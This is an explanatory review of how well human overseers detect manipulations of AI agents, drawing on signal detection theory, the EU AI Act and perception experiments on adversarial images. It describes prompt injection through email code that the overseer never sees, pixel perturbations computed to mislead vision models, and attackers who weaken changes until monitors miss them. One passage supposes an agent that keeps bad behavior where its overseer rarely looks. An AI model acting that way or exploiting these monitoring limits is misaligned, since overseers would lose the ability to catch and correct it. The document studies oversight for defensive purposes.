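# Limits of Human Monitoring When Manipulations Fall Below Perceptual Thresholds

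## How detection by a human observer is measured

An AI agent is a program that uses a machine-learning model to carry out a task over many steps. It reads documents, web pages or images, reasons about them in writing, keeps notes from one step to the next, and takes actions such as sending an email or paying a bill. A manipulation is a change to what an agent reads, sees, remembers or reasons that is meant to alter what it does. An overseer is the person responsible for noticing when something is wrong with an agent and acting on it.

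How much manipulation an overseer can notice depends partly on perception, which psychologists have studied since the nineteenth century. The experimental methods come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive. The mathematics comes from signal detection theory, which Wixted describes as a framework for understanding decisions under uncertainty (*Signal Detection Theory*, 2026).

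### Undisplayed, sub-threshold and overlooked manipulations

One example is an agent that pays a company's suppliers. It opens each incoming email, reads the attached invoice as an image, compares the amount with the purchase order and prepares a bank transfer. An overseer in the accounts department sees the email, the invoice, a short summary of the agent's reasoning and the proposed transfer, then approves the transfer or stops it.

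An attacker who wants to redirect a payment could write an instruction into a part of the email that the agent's software reads but the overseer's mail program does not display, such as a comment in the underlying code. This is an undisplayed manipulation, meaning that it never appears on the overseer's screen. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) models the environment as a list of variables, and if a person cannot observe one of them, the person's measurements contain no information about it. Training and effort make no difference. The overseer may still see an effect of the manipulation, such as an unfamiliar account number in the proposed transfer, but that is separate evidence with its own chance of detection.

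The attacker could also slightly change the brightness of many pixels in the invoice image so that the agent's vision model misreads the account number. The overseer's screen shows the whole altered image, but to her it looks much like the original. A manipulation is sub-threshold if it appears on the screen but is too faint for her to detect reliably.

The attacker could instead replace the account number in ordinary black type. Anyone who compared it with the company's records would see the change at once, but the overseer, on her fortieth invoice of the morning, misses it and approves the invoice. A visible change that the overseer misses is an overlooked manipulation.

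The failures look the same in the company's log, because in each one an attacker changed something and the overseer approved the payment. An experimenter can tell them apart by showing the overseer the clean and manipulated versions side by side, telling her that exactly one contains a change, and asking which. If she had overlooked the change, she will now nearly always pick the right one. If the change is below her perceptual threshold, she will do somewhat better than chance, or no better. If the change isn't displayed, the two screens are identical and she can only guess. Psychologists call this a forced-choice test because the observer must pick which of two or more items contains the signal, their general term for whatever the observer is trying to detect.

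### Thresholds

The experimenter repeats the test many times with image changes of different strengths. When the strength is zero, the overseer guesses and gets 50% right. As the strength rises, her score climbs toward 100%. The psychometric function is the curve that relates her score to the strength of the change.

Experimenters can also plot it from a yes-no task, in which the observer sees one item at a time and reports whether the signal is there. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of faces hidden in a noisy background at six levels of contrast. Half the trials contain no face, the other half are split equally among the six levels, and the order is random. Because observers cannot tell which level is coming, they cannot be more cautious at one level than at another, so the rate of false reports on trials without a face applies to all six.

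A threshold is the signal strength at which an observer reaches an agreed level of success, often 75% correct when choosing between two options. The 75% level is a convenient convention because it is halfway between guessing and perfect accuracy, but it doesn't mark a change in the observer. An experimenter who used 90% instead would report a higher threshold for the same person looking at the same images. If sensitivity (defined below) rises in proportion to signal strength, the 90% threshold is about 1.9 times the 75% threshold. A "sub-threshold" signal is hard to detect reliably, but it isn't necessarily invisible. On the same assumption, an observer facing a signal at half the 75% threshold still chooses correctly about 63% of the time.

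The just noticeable difference is the threshold for telling two stimuli apart, the smallest difference that an observer can detect at the agreed level of success. Landy notes that for brightness, size, weight, speed and loudness, it is roughly proportional to the intensity of the starting stimulus, a regularity known as Weber's law. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 grams would need a difference of about 4 grams when starting from 200 grams. The same physical change can therefore be above threshold in one setting and below it in another.

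### From hard thresholds to signal detection theory

In older theories, the threshold was a real barrier in the senses. In the simplest version, the high-threshold model, the observer always detects a signal that crosses the barrier, and a signal that doesn't cross leaves no trace. Clean items never cross the barrier, so any report of a signal on a clean item must be a guess.

The model is easy to write down. Two quantities describe an observer's answers: the hit rate, which is the share of manipulated items that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean items that the observer wrongly reports. If a signal crosses the barrier with probability p, and the observer otherwise guesses "yes" with probability g, then

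hit rate = p + (1 − p)g

false-alarm rate = g

An experimenter who assumes that every false alarm is a guess, and that observers guess equally often when they fail to detect a manipulation, can estimate the true detection rate as p = (hit rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate).

Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, treated detection as a statistical decision. They studied people looking for light signals against a uniformly lit background, used the theory to predict the results of yes-no and forced-choice experiments, and reported experiments that supported its internal consistency. David Green and John Swets set out the full theory in a 1966 book.

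In signal detection theory, every item, clean or manipulated, produces some evidence of manipulation in the observer, with no barrier that it must first cross. The amount varies between occasions even for the same item, partly because of noise in the nervous system. Manipulated items produce more evidence on average, but the two distributions overlap. The observer chooses a level of evidence and reports a manipulation whenever an item exceeds it. A false alarm occurs when a clean item happens to exceed that level, so the observer need not have guessed.

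The two accounts predict different results when an observer becomes more or less willing to say "yes". A receiver operating characteristic curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as that willingness varies and the signal stays constant. Experimenters can vary willingness through instructions or through payments for right and wrong answers. Asking for confidence ratings requires fewer trials. With a five-point scale, the experimenter can count only the most confident answers as "yes", then the top two categories, then the top three, then the top four, which gives four points on the curve from one set of trials.

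The high-threshold model predicts a straight line to the top right-hand corner, where the observer says "yes" to everything. Signal detection theory predicts a curve that bows toward the top left. Measured curves are bowed, which a chapter from the US National Academies gives as one reason to reject the high-threshold model. Landy describes a variant in which clean items sometimes trigger the "detect" state too. It predicts two straight segments that meet at a corner.

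*Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986) contains the broadest collection of measured curves. Its examples come from vision, memory and animal learning, and from practical fields including medical imaging, weather forecasting and lie detection. In one vision experiment, four observers made nearly 1,200 judgments about a flash of light. In a medical study, twelve radiologists read brain scans from 136 patients. Swets replotted the curves on axes that turn the curves of normal distributions into straight lines. Straight lines fitted the data well, whereas the main threshold models would have produced visible bends. Swets knew of no measured curve that supported another form. The sample was illustrative, and Swets chose the psychological and medical experiments partly because they had enough trials to show a clear shape. Even so, finding the same pattern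 in fields as different as pigeon learning and radiology is difficult to reconcile with a hard threshold.

The dispute matters for oversight because the two models predict very different detection rates when an overseer has to reduce false alarms. Suppose an overseer flags 68% of manipulated payments and 32% of clean ones, and her employer tells her to reduce false alarms to 1%. Under the high-threshold model, she would lose only her lucky guesses and still catch about 54% of manipulations. Under the standard form of signal detection theory, she would catch about 8.5%.

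### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory uses two numbers to describe an observer, both calculated with the function z. This function converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The function Φ converts a position back into a proportion.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

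c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is how far apart manipulated and clean items lie in the observer's evidence, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a manipulation. It is zero when the observer draws the line midway between the two distributions, and a higher c means fewer reports. Solving the two equations for the rates gives

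hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Landy works through an observer who sees 60 items with a signal and 60 without, and who scores 47 hits and 21 false alarms. The rates are 78% and 35%, and their z values are 0.784 and −0.385, so d′ is about 1.17. By the formula above c is about −0.20, a slight readiness to say "yes". (Landy measures c from the center of the clean distribution and so reports 0.385 for the same data. The two conventions differ by half of d′.)

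A single accuracy score mixes an observer's sensitivity (d′) with their criterion (c). Suppose two overseers both have a d′ of 2. One sets a neutral criterion (c = 0), catches 84% of manipulated items and wrongly stops 16% of clean ones. The other sets a more cautious criterion (c = 1), catches 50% and wrongly stops about 2%. On a test where half the items are manipulated, the neutral overseer gets 84% right and the cautious one 74%. Their employer might conclude that the neutral overseer is better at telling manipulated items from clean ones, although both are equally sensitive.

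*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) raises the same problem about long monitoring sessions, where researchers have often recorded only how many targets people catch. Hits can fall because sensitivity has dropped or because the criterion has risen. False alarms distinguish the two, since they go up when sensitivity drops and down when the criterion rises. But people on watch often make almost no false alarms from the start, so the rate can barely fall when the criterion rises, and the two causes look alike in the data.

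In a small experiment, an observer may make no false alarms, and d′ then cannot be calculated because the function z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Landy describes a common correction, which adds half a trial to each possible outcome in the affected row. An observer who correctly passes all of 20 clean items then gets an estimated false-alarm rate of 2.4%, which comes mostly from the correction. Twenty clean items are far too few to distinguish an overseer who wrongly stops one payment in a hundred from one who wrongly stops one in a thousand.

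When d′ is zero, the formulas for the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both reduce to Φ(−c), so the two rates are equal wherever the criterion is set. An overseer who reports 90% of payments catches 90% of the manipulated ones but also blocks 90% of the legitimate ones. *Signal Detection Theory*, an online classroom exercise from Hanover College, uses this result to show a problem with the older definition of a threshold as the strength at which people report a signal half the time. A student sets d′ to zero, which makes the signal identical to its absence, and then moves the criterion until the hit rate passes 50%. By the older definition, the signal is now above threshold. With d′ at 7, the student can move the criterion the other way until the hit rate drops below 50%, which puts an unmistakable signal below threshold.

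If a manipulation is not displayed and has no visible effect, the overseer's sensitivity (d′) to it is exactly zero. Warnings, penalties and appeals to be careful can then change only the response criterion (c). In other cases, the best value of c depends on how common manipulations are and how serious each kind of error is. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) applies this calculation to people working with automated classifiers.

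### What a forced-choice score implies for an overseer at work

Forced choice largely avoids the problem of the criterion. The observer has two items, gets some evidence from each, and picks the one with more. On average the manipulated item leads by d′. The evidence from each item varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The observer is right whenever the difference favors the manipulated item, which gives

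proportion correct = Φ(d′/√2)

Landy proves that this proportion also equals the area under the observer's receiver operating curve in the yes-no task. The method has some bias, because the formula assumes that people favor neither position, but they often favor one when the two items appear one after the other.

The formula converts the conventional threshold into a sensitivity. A score of 75% requires d′/√2 to equal z(75%), which is 0.674, so d′ is about 0.95. An observer exactly at threshold has manipulated and clean items a little less than one standard deviation apart. (A d′ of 1, the level that Landy gives as an example for the just noticeable difference, corresponds to 76% correct, so the two conventions nearly agree.)

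In the accounts department, the same observer checks the 500 payments the agent prepares each day, nearly all of them legitimate. With a neutral criterion she would catch 68% of manipulations, but she would also stop about 160 legitimate payments a day, which no employer would tolerate. Suppose instead that the company allows her a false-alarm rate of 1%, or about five wrongly stopped payments a day. Since z(1%) is −2.33, her hit rate is Φ(0.95 − 2.33), or Φ(−1.37), which is about 8.5%, so she misses more than nine manipulations in ten. Her eyesight is the same as in the laboratory, where she picked out the altered image three times in four. But there she had a clean copy for comparison, knew that one of the two items contained a change, and faced no consequences for a wrong answer.

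If clean and manipulated items produce equally variable evidence, the same calculation gives the following hit rates for other sensitivities and false-alarm limits.

| Sensitivity (d′) | Correct in forced choice | Hit rate at 5% false alarms | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 24% | 8.5% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 92% | 64% | 37% | 14% |
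| 3 | 98% | 91% | 75% | 46% |

An observer with a d′ of 2 scores 92% on a forced-choice test but catches only 37% of manipulations at a 1% false-alarm rate. At a d′ of 3, the forced-choice score is nearly perfect, but the observer still misses one manipulation in four at the same false-alarm rate.

These hit rates are less certain than they look, because the evidence is often not equally variable for clean items and items with a signal. On Swets's straightened axes, equal variability gives a line with a slope of 1, but the measured slopes mostly ran from 0.5 to 1.5. The slope is the standard deviation for clean items divided by that for items with a signal, so a slope below 1 means the evidence varies more for items with a signal. Some signals then stand out strongly, and a strict observer catches more signals than equal variability would predict.

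The slope has a large effect on the example. With the forced-choice score held at 75%, the hit rate at 1% false alarms is about 34% for a slope of 0.5 and about 1% for a slope of 1.5. For the four observers in the light-flash experiment, whose slopes ran from 0.71 to 0.89, it would be between 12% and 20%. The 8.5% figure is best read as the textbook case within a wide range. Swets preferred the area under the curve to d′ as a measure of accuracy because the area allows for varying slopes, but the area alone does not determine the hit rate at a strict criterion either. Measuring what overseers catch at 1% false alarms requires testing them close to that rate, with enough clean items to estimate it.

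### Adversarial perturbations and the size of a change

The best-studied candidates for sub-threshold manipulation are adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that are computed to make a machine-learning model err. Researchers often state the size of a perturbation as ε, the most that any pixel value may change on a scale of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, also written 8/255, each value may rise or fall by up to eight steps. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explained how such small changes can cause an error. A simple linear model multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight, the total shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays the same. For neural networks,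 the paper proposed the perturbation η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J a measure of the model's error. This moves each pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the error. The paper's example altered a photograph with an ε of .007 on the network's own numerical scale, equivalent to the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and called the change "imperceptibly small". That description dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect. Goodfellow and colleagues summarize that work as finding that, on some sets of images, the human eye could not distinguish the altered images from the originals. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces such pairs as seeming identical to the human eye. But ε limits pixel values and does not give the d′ of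 a person looking at the image. Measuring d′ requires an experiment with human observers.

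## Three views of what a human monitor can contribute

Researchers disagree about what stops a human overseer from noticing a manipulation, and so about how much an overseer can add to the security of an AI agent. In adversarial machine learning and agent security, a common position is that perception sets the limit, because some manipulations give a person nothing usable to see (the perceptual-limit view). Some vision scientists reply that manipulations are often called "imperceptible" without being tested, and that people respond to more than they report (the residual-sensitivity view). Researchers from psychology, human-computer interaction, law and philosophy attribute the limit to attention, expectation, workload and trust, which an employer can influence (the working-conditions view).

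Someone can hold one of these views about hidden text and another about a swapped account number without contradiction. People disagree about which limit accounts for most failures in practice. The answer affects whether a company should spend its money on automatic detectors or on improving its overseers' jobs.

### The perceptual-limit view

The clearest case for this view is a manipulation that is never displayed to the overseer. Her sensitivity to it is zero, so training and bonuses can change how many emails she reports but cannot help her tell the manipulated ones from the rest.

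A weaker version of the argument covers changes that appear on the screen but are very faint. If clean and manipulated items produce equally variable evidence, an observer's hit rate can exceed her false-alarm rate by at most 2Φ(d′/2) − 1, and only if she uses a neutral criterion. With a d′ of 0.2, the maximum difference is 8 percentage points. Being more diligent helps only if it raises d′.

One view is that detection should be left to machines, because software can work on the same data as the agent. A program can search an email's code for text that doesn't appear on screen. It can also compare every pixel of an invoice with a stored original, and detect a change of one step out of 255 as reliably as a change of 200.

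The case against relying on human monitors is stronger when an attacker chooses the signal. An attacker who knows what overseers notice can weaken a change until they miss it, whereas a tumor on a brain scan doesn't become fainter because radiologists get better at spotting tumors.

In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) examine how attackers could target oversight itself. In their diagram of information flows, users' inputs go to the AI system, while the overseer receives the system's operational parameters, decision support from separate software and any reports that users send. An attacker who corrupts one of these channels changes the information the overseer relies on. Attackers can also manipulate the explanations an AI system gives for its decisions, which hides the real reasons. Citing earlier work, Ditz and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as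 embedding "imperceptible patterns" in inputs. They still want to keep human oversight and make it secure, and the protective measures they review include user training as well as encryption and intrusion detection.

The argument is conclusive only for a manipulation that leaves no trace on the screen. An attacker usually wants the agent to do something, and a monitor may be able to see that action without seeing what caused it, as with the unfamiliar account number in the proposed transfer. For faint image changes, the argument also depends on d′ being close to zero, which only experiments on people can establish.

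### The residual-sensitivity view

The case for residual sensitivity starts from the difference between what people report and what they can distinguish. In vision science experiments, Zhou and Firestone asked people to guess how a machine would label images made to fool it, and Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether very small perturbations sway people's choices.

The observer at threshold who chose correctly 75% of the time reported only about 8.5% of manipulations when her false alarms were limited to 1%, so her reports alone would make her seem almost unable to see them.

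A change may also affect people who never report it. An experimenter can ask which of two pictures looks more like a cat without mentioning that an attacker's software altered one of them. If the alteration shifts people's answers at all, they have picked up some information about it. The claim that the display carries no usable signal is then false for that alteration, even if nobody can identify what changed.

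This could help or hurt an overseer. She might detect more if her employer asked her to compare images instead of reporting what she sees. But pixel changes that make the agent's vision model read a 3 as an 8 might also bias her toward reading an 8, which would make her check less independent of the agent's error than it appears.

The main difficulty with the residual-sensitivity view is that the effect is small. An observer who picks the altered image 55% of the time has some sensitivity, which an experimenter can demonstrate with enough trials. But her d′ is only about 0.18, and at a false-alarm rate of 1% she would catch about 1.6% of manipulations. Even if the view is correct about human vision, the company could still need an automatic detector.

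### The working-conditions view

Supporters of the working-conditions view focus mainly on errors that an overseer could catch but doesn't. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight cannot be effective unless people reliably detect errors, meaning both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They propose using signal detection theory to study how factors in the task, the system and the person affect an overseer's sensitivity and tendency to report. Applying the theory to unfairness requires researchers to choose a fairness standard first, because without one nobody can say which reports are hits. Manipulation is simpler in this respect, since an attacker either changed something or did not.

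Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what an overseer needs in order to reduce risk. They give four conditions:

- causal power, meaning that some action open to her would make a relevant difference
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation to choose that action
- self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and follow through, which includes keeping her attention on the job
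- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly

Good eyesight helps with only one of these. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which could be so uneventful that a normal person's mind would inevitably wander. They would call that oversight ineffective even if every problem appeared on the screen.

They then list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, from the system's design to exhaustion and time pressure, and link fourteen of them to epistemic access. One is automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output without checking it. This is especially likely when the system is reliable, because shifting attention to other work is then rational. Another is independent thinking, which is harder for an overseer who sees the agent's answer first, because she tends to notice evidence that agrees with it. The overseer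 in the accounts department could guard against this by reading the account number from the invoice before the software shows her the agent's reading.

Accountability can improve or weaken oversight. An overseer who expects to justify her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she must file a report every time she overrides the system, she may let doubtful outputs through. In signal detection terms, the paperwork raises her criterion for intervening without changing her sensitivity.

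*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* is a conceptual paper. The links it draws between factors and conditions are partly hypotheses, which Sterz and colleagues say need considerable empirical research. They describe existing evidence on human oversight as mixed, since operators caught automated systems' errors in some studies and relied on the systems too much in others. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls work design an overlooked but critical dimension of oversight.

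### Access to cues, detection and interpretation

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out a broader framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They count "spotting malicious manipulation" among the tasks of human oversight. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which overseers gather evidence from cues until they have enough to justify stepping in, and they identify three preconditions for doing it successfully.

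Information availability is whether the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely. It is lacking when text is hidden from the monitor or a warning arrives after the bank has sent the money. Better logs, alerts and access to the agent's inputs can improve it.

Information detection is whether the overseer notices a cue and can distinguish it from others. This precondition covers both manipulations below the overseer's perceptual threshold and those that are visible but overlooked, although the two call for different remedies. A cleaner screen or more time may help the overseer notice a plainly visible account number, but will do little to reveal a pixel change far below the threshold.

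Information interpretation is whether she draws the right conclusion from what she has noticed. She may see that an account number is new and assume that the supplier has changed banks. Her prior beliefs affect her interpretation, as do the downsides she sees in making a mistake or intervening. Gaube and colleagues suggest training, feedback on past decisions, and clear standards for what counts as a problem.

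A hypothetical example illustrates why the division is useful. Suppose a telling cue reaches the screen in 90% of attacks, and the overseer notices half of those cues and correctly interprets 80% of the ones she notices. She then catches 36% of attacks. Perfect interpretation would raise that to 45%, and perfect noticing to 72%. In its simplest form, the perceptual-limit argument is that better noticing and interpretation achieve nothing if no cue ever reaches the screen.

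The framework also covers oversight beyond the moment of approval. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or others look for patterns over days or weeks, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. An auditor reviewing a month of payments might notice that six suppliers changed their bank details in the same week, a pattern that can't be seen in any single invoice.

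Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The exercise showed that the template can help people find gaps in a plan, but the researchers did not measure whether overseers then catch more errors. They also accept that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many models or agents interact.

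### Whether using agents erodes oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are more skeptical in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They agree that working conditions matter, but they think that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the work itself wears down the abilities an overseer needs.

The argument begins with a person who both uses an agent and supervises it. She wants her task finished, but the agent repeatedly interrupts her for permission to continue. After enough routine requests, she stops reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can review them.

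Over a longer period, she also gets less practice at the underlying task. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases when she must take over. Fatigue and lost skill would look different in an experiment. An overseer who approves by habit has a higher criterion, which a rest or a change of incentives may lower. An overseer who has forgotten what a normal set of accounts looks like has a lower d′, which takes longer to restore.

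Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers may treat user approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. Tired overseers approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so training favors such plans, which encourage less scrutiny. This loop could start without anyone intending to deceive the overseer. An agent that could predict what its overseer rarely inspects might also keep bad behavior where she is unlikely to look.

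Mitchell and colleagues argue that judging a search result is much easier than following a multi-step plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too quickly for users to catch up. This is their reply to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They also dispute the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, because an exhausted overseer may not read them and an incorrect explanation can make her trust the agent more.

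Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on research into overreliance, skill loss and critical thinking, and on users' own accounts of losing focus. It doesn't measure how many manipulated actions an overseer misses after months of work with an agent, so the feedback loop it describes is a prediction. The argument still raises a problem for anyone testing a redesigned job, because an improvement measured over one afternoon may not last. They propose changes to both agents and workplaces, including some that don't rely on the overseer's judgment in the moment, such as rotating staff and auditing past decisions.

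### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, as consolidated on 27 July 2026, providers must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

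- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

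Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate. Sterz and colleagues observe that its list of what overseers must be able to do never mentions the system's input, which can be as important to understand as the output. This matters for manipulation because altered emails and images reach an agent as input. The duty to monitor for anomalies could cover the visible effects of an attack, but the list does not explicitly require that overseers be able to see what the agent read.

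The provision on automation bias is also hard to apply. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between simple checklists that may be ineffective and empirical tests that require many resources. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) interprets effective oversight as human involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", which a checklist alone could not establish.

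As of December 2026, the requirements of Article 14 do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The rules generally apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices does not obviously belong to either group.

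### Factual questions that divide the views

Several disagreements between the views are open to experiment:

- Can people see the image changes that fool machines? The perceptual-limit view requires a d′ near zero at the perturbation sizes attackers use.
- Do changes that people fail to report still influence their judgments? If so, the display carries some signal, but it may be too weak to help an overseer with a single invoice.
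- How much does detection fall during a long watch? The working-conditions view predicts that people will miss even plainly visible targets. It also matters whether their sensitivity drops or their criterion rises, because the remedies differ.
- Do people miss more manipulations when manipulations are rare? Laboratory tests often include a target in half the trials, whereas an accounts department might see one attack in a year.
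- Do people who supervise working agents notice when an attacker has steered one? Here the overseer may have visible actions to judge as well as inputs, along with a task of her own to finish.
- Does an agent's written reasoning reveal a manipulation? It could bring evidence of a hidden instruction onto the screen, provided that the text reflects what drove the agent's behavior and the overseer finds the relevant passage.
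- Does redesigning the job increase detection without a matching increase in false alarms, and does the gain last? A lasting gain would support the working-conditions view. If it faded as overseers lost practice, the result would favor Mitchell and colleagues.

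## Whether people can see the image changes that fool machines

The perceptual-limit view requires people's sensitivity (d′) to the image changes attackers use to be close to zero. Researchers who design attacks seldom test this properly. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed work on attacks that recolor or redraw images. Many papers did not assess how the altered images looked, and others relied on automatic scores. Those that asked people usually left out necessary details, such as who took part or whether anyone checked that participants were paying attention.

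In a few experiments, people looked for smaller changes, and the results at first seem to conflict. At ε = 8, participants flagged over 80% of altered images in one experiment and 27.4% in another. All of these experiments test whether people can spot a change, which is a separate question from whether an unnoticed change can influence them.

### Judging one image at a time

The higher figure comes from an online survey of 330 people in Redgrave and Czajka (2025), *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. Each participant saw 50 images and answered whether each one was altered. The images were ten photographs of birds in five versions (the clean original and copies altered at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8). Before starting, participants saw a clean photograph and one altered at ε = 8 to learn what to look for, then a second example at ε = 1 to see how hard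 the task could be.

Participants nearly always missed the changes at ε = 1. They flagged most of the images at ε = 4 and over 80% at ε = 8. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that when a model fails on an image altered at ε = 8, even an untrained operator can usually identify the cause.

That conclusion depends on how often participants flagged clean images, which Redgrave and Czajka plot in a chart but do not state as a number. A hit rate of 80% can go with almost any sensitivity:

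| False-alarm rate | d′ if the hit rate is 80% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 0 |

In the bottom row, participants flag 80% of all images. Four in five of the survey's 50 images were altered, so someone who flagged every image without looking would have been right 80% of the time.

The bottom rows are unlikely because the survey mixed several strengths, and the same false-alarm rate applies to all of them, as in Landy's example of hidden faces. Anyone who often flagged clean images would have flagged images at ε = 1 at least as often, but participants rarely flagged those. If they flagged fewer than 20% of the images at ε = 1, their false-alarm rate was also below 20%, and their d′ at ε = 8 was at least 1.7.

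In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had people judge 25 altered and 25 clean images. At ε = 16, people flagged 42% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.85. At ε = 8, they flagged 27.4% of the altered images and 6.9% of the clean ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.88.

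Zhao and colleagues point out that people looking for alterations missed 58% of the altered images at ε = 16. But these people were very reluctant to say "altered" (c was about 1.1). With a neutral criterion and the same d′, they would have flagged about 82% of the altered images and 18% of the clean ones. Their detection rate of 42% with 2% false alarms shows more sensitivity than a rate of 80% with 50% false alarms would.

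This is also the only experiment in which people's false-alarm rate was close to what an accounts department might tolerate. The estimate is based on few errors, since each person saw 25 clean images and a 2% rate means one false alarm for every two people. If the true false-alarm rate was 4%, d′ at ε = 16 was about 1.55.

### Comparing two images

Altered images should be easier to spot beside a clean copy. In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) showed 26 volunteers pairs of face photographs side by side and asked which one was altered. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs at each of three alteration strengths (ε), for 780 judgments per strength. They identified the altered photograph in 35% of pairs at ε = 4, 60.8% at ε = 8 and 88.3% at ε = 16.

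Volunteers could also answer that the two photographs were the same, so this was not quite a forced choice. "Same" was always wrong, because every pair contained an altered photograph. Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance performance because there were three possible answers. But a volunteer who sees no difference has no reason to choose among the three at random. Her score could range from 0%, if she always answers "same", to about 50%, if she never does.

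A score of 35% could therefore come from a group with no sensitivity that answered "same" to 30% of the pairs and guessed on the rest. It could equally come from a group with real sensitivity that answered "same" to half the pairs and chose correctly in 70% of the rest. Xu and colleagues report only the total error rate, which combines wrong choices with "same" answers. The result at ε = 4 is consistent with a d′ of zero but does not establish it.

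The scores at higher strengths are more informative because they set a floor on d′. Treating the 60.8% at ε = 8 as a forced-choice score gives a d′ of √2 × 0.274, or about 0.39. The true value is probably higher, because without the "same" option volunteers would have had to guess on the pairs they called "same", and some of those guesses would have been right. If they answered "same" to a fifth of the pairs and would have guessed half of those correctly, d′ was about 0.77. At ε = 16 the floor is about 1.7.

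In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could see much smaller, computed perturbations that altered the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual system. Fifty people recruited online completed about 138,000 trials. In each trial, two images appeared one after the other for a tenth of a second each, and the participant reported whether they were identical. Half the trials paired a clean image with its altered version, and the other half repeated one image, either clean or altered.

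At ε = 1, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one of every ten trials, the two images were entirely different photographs. Participants got 97.4% of those trials right, so inattention doesn't explain the low score.

ε has a different meaning in this experiment than in the others. Guo and colleagues squared the change in every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, added up the squares and took the square root. By that measure, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73. A change of 1, spread evenly over a color image 224 pixels wide and high, is about two-thirds of one step on the scale of 0 to 255. Treating the experiment as evidence about ε = 1 in the usual sense would overstate the size of the change.

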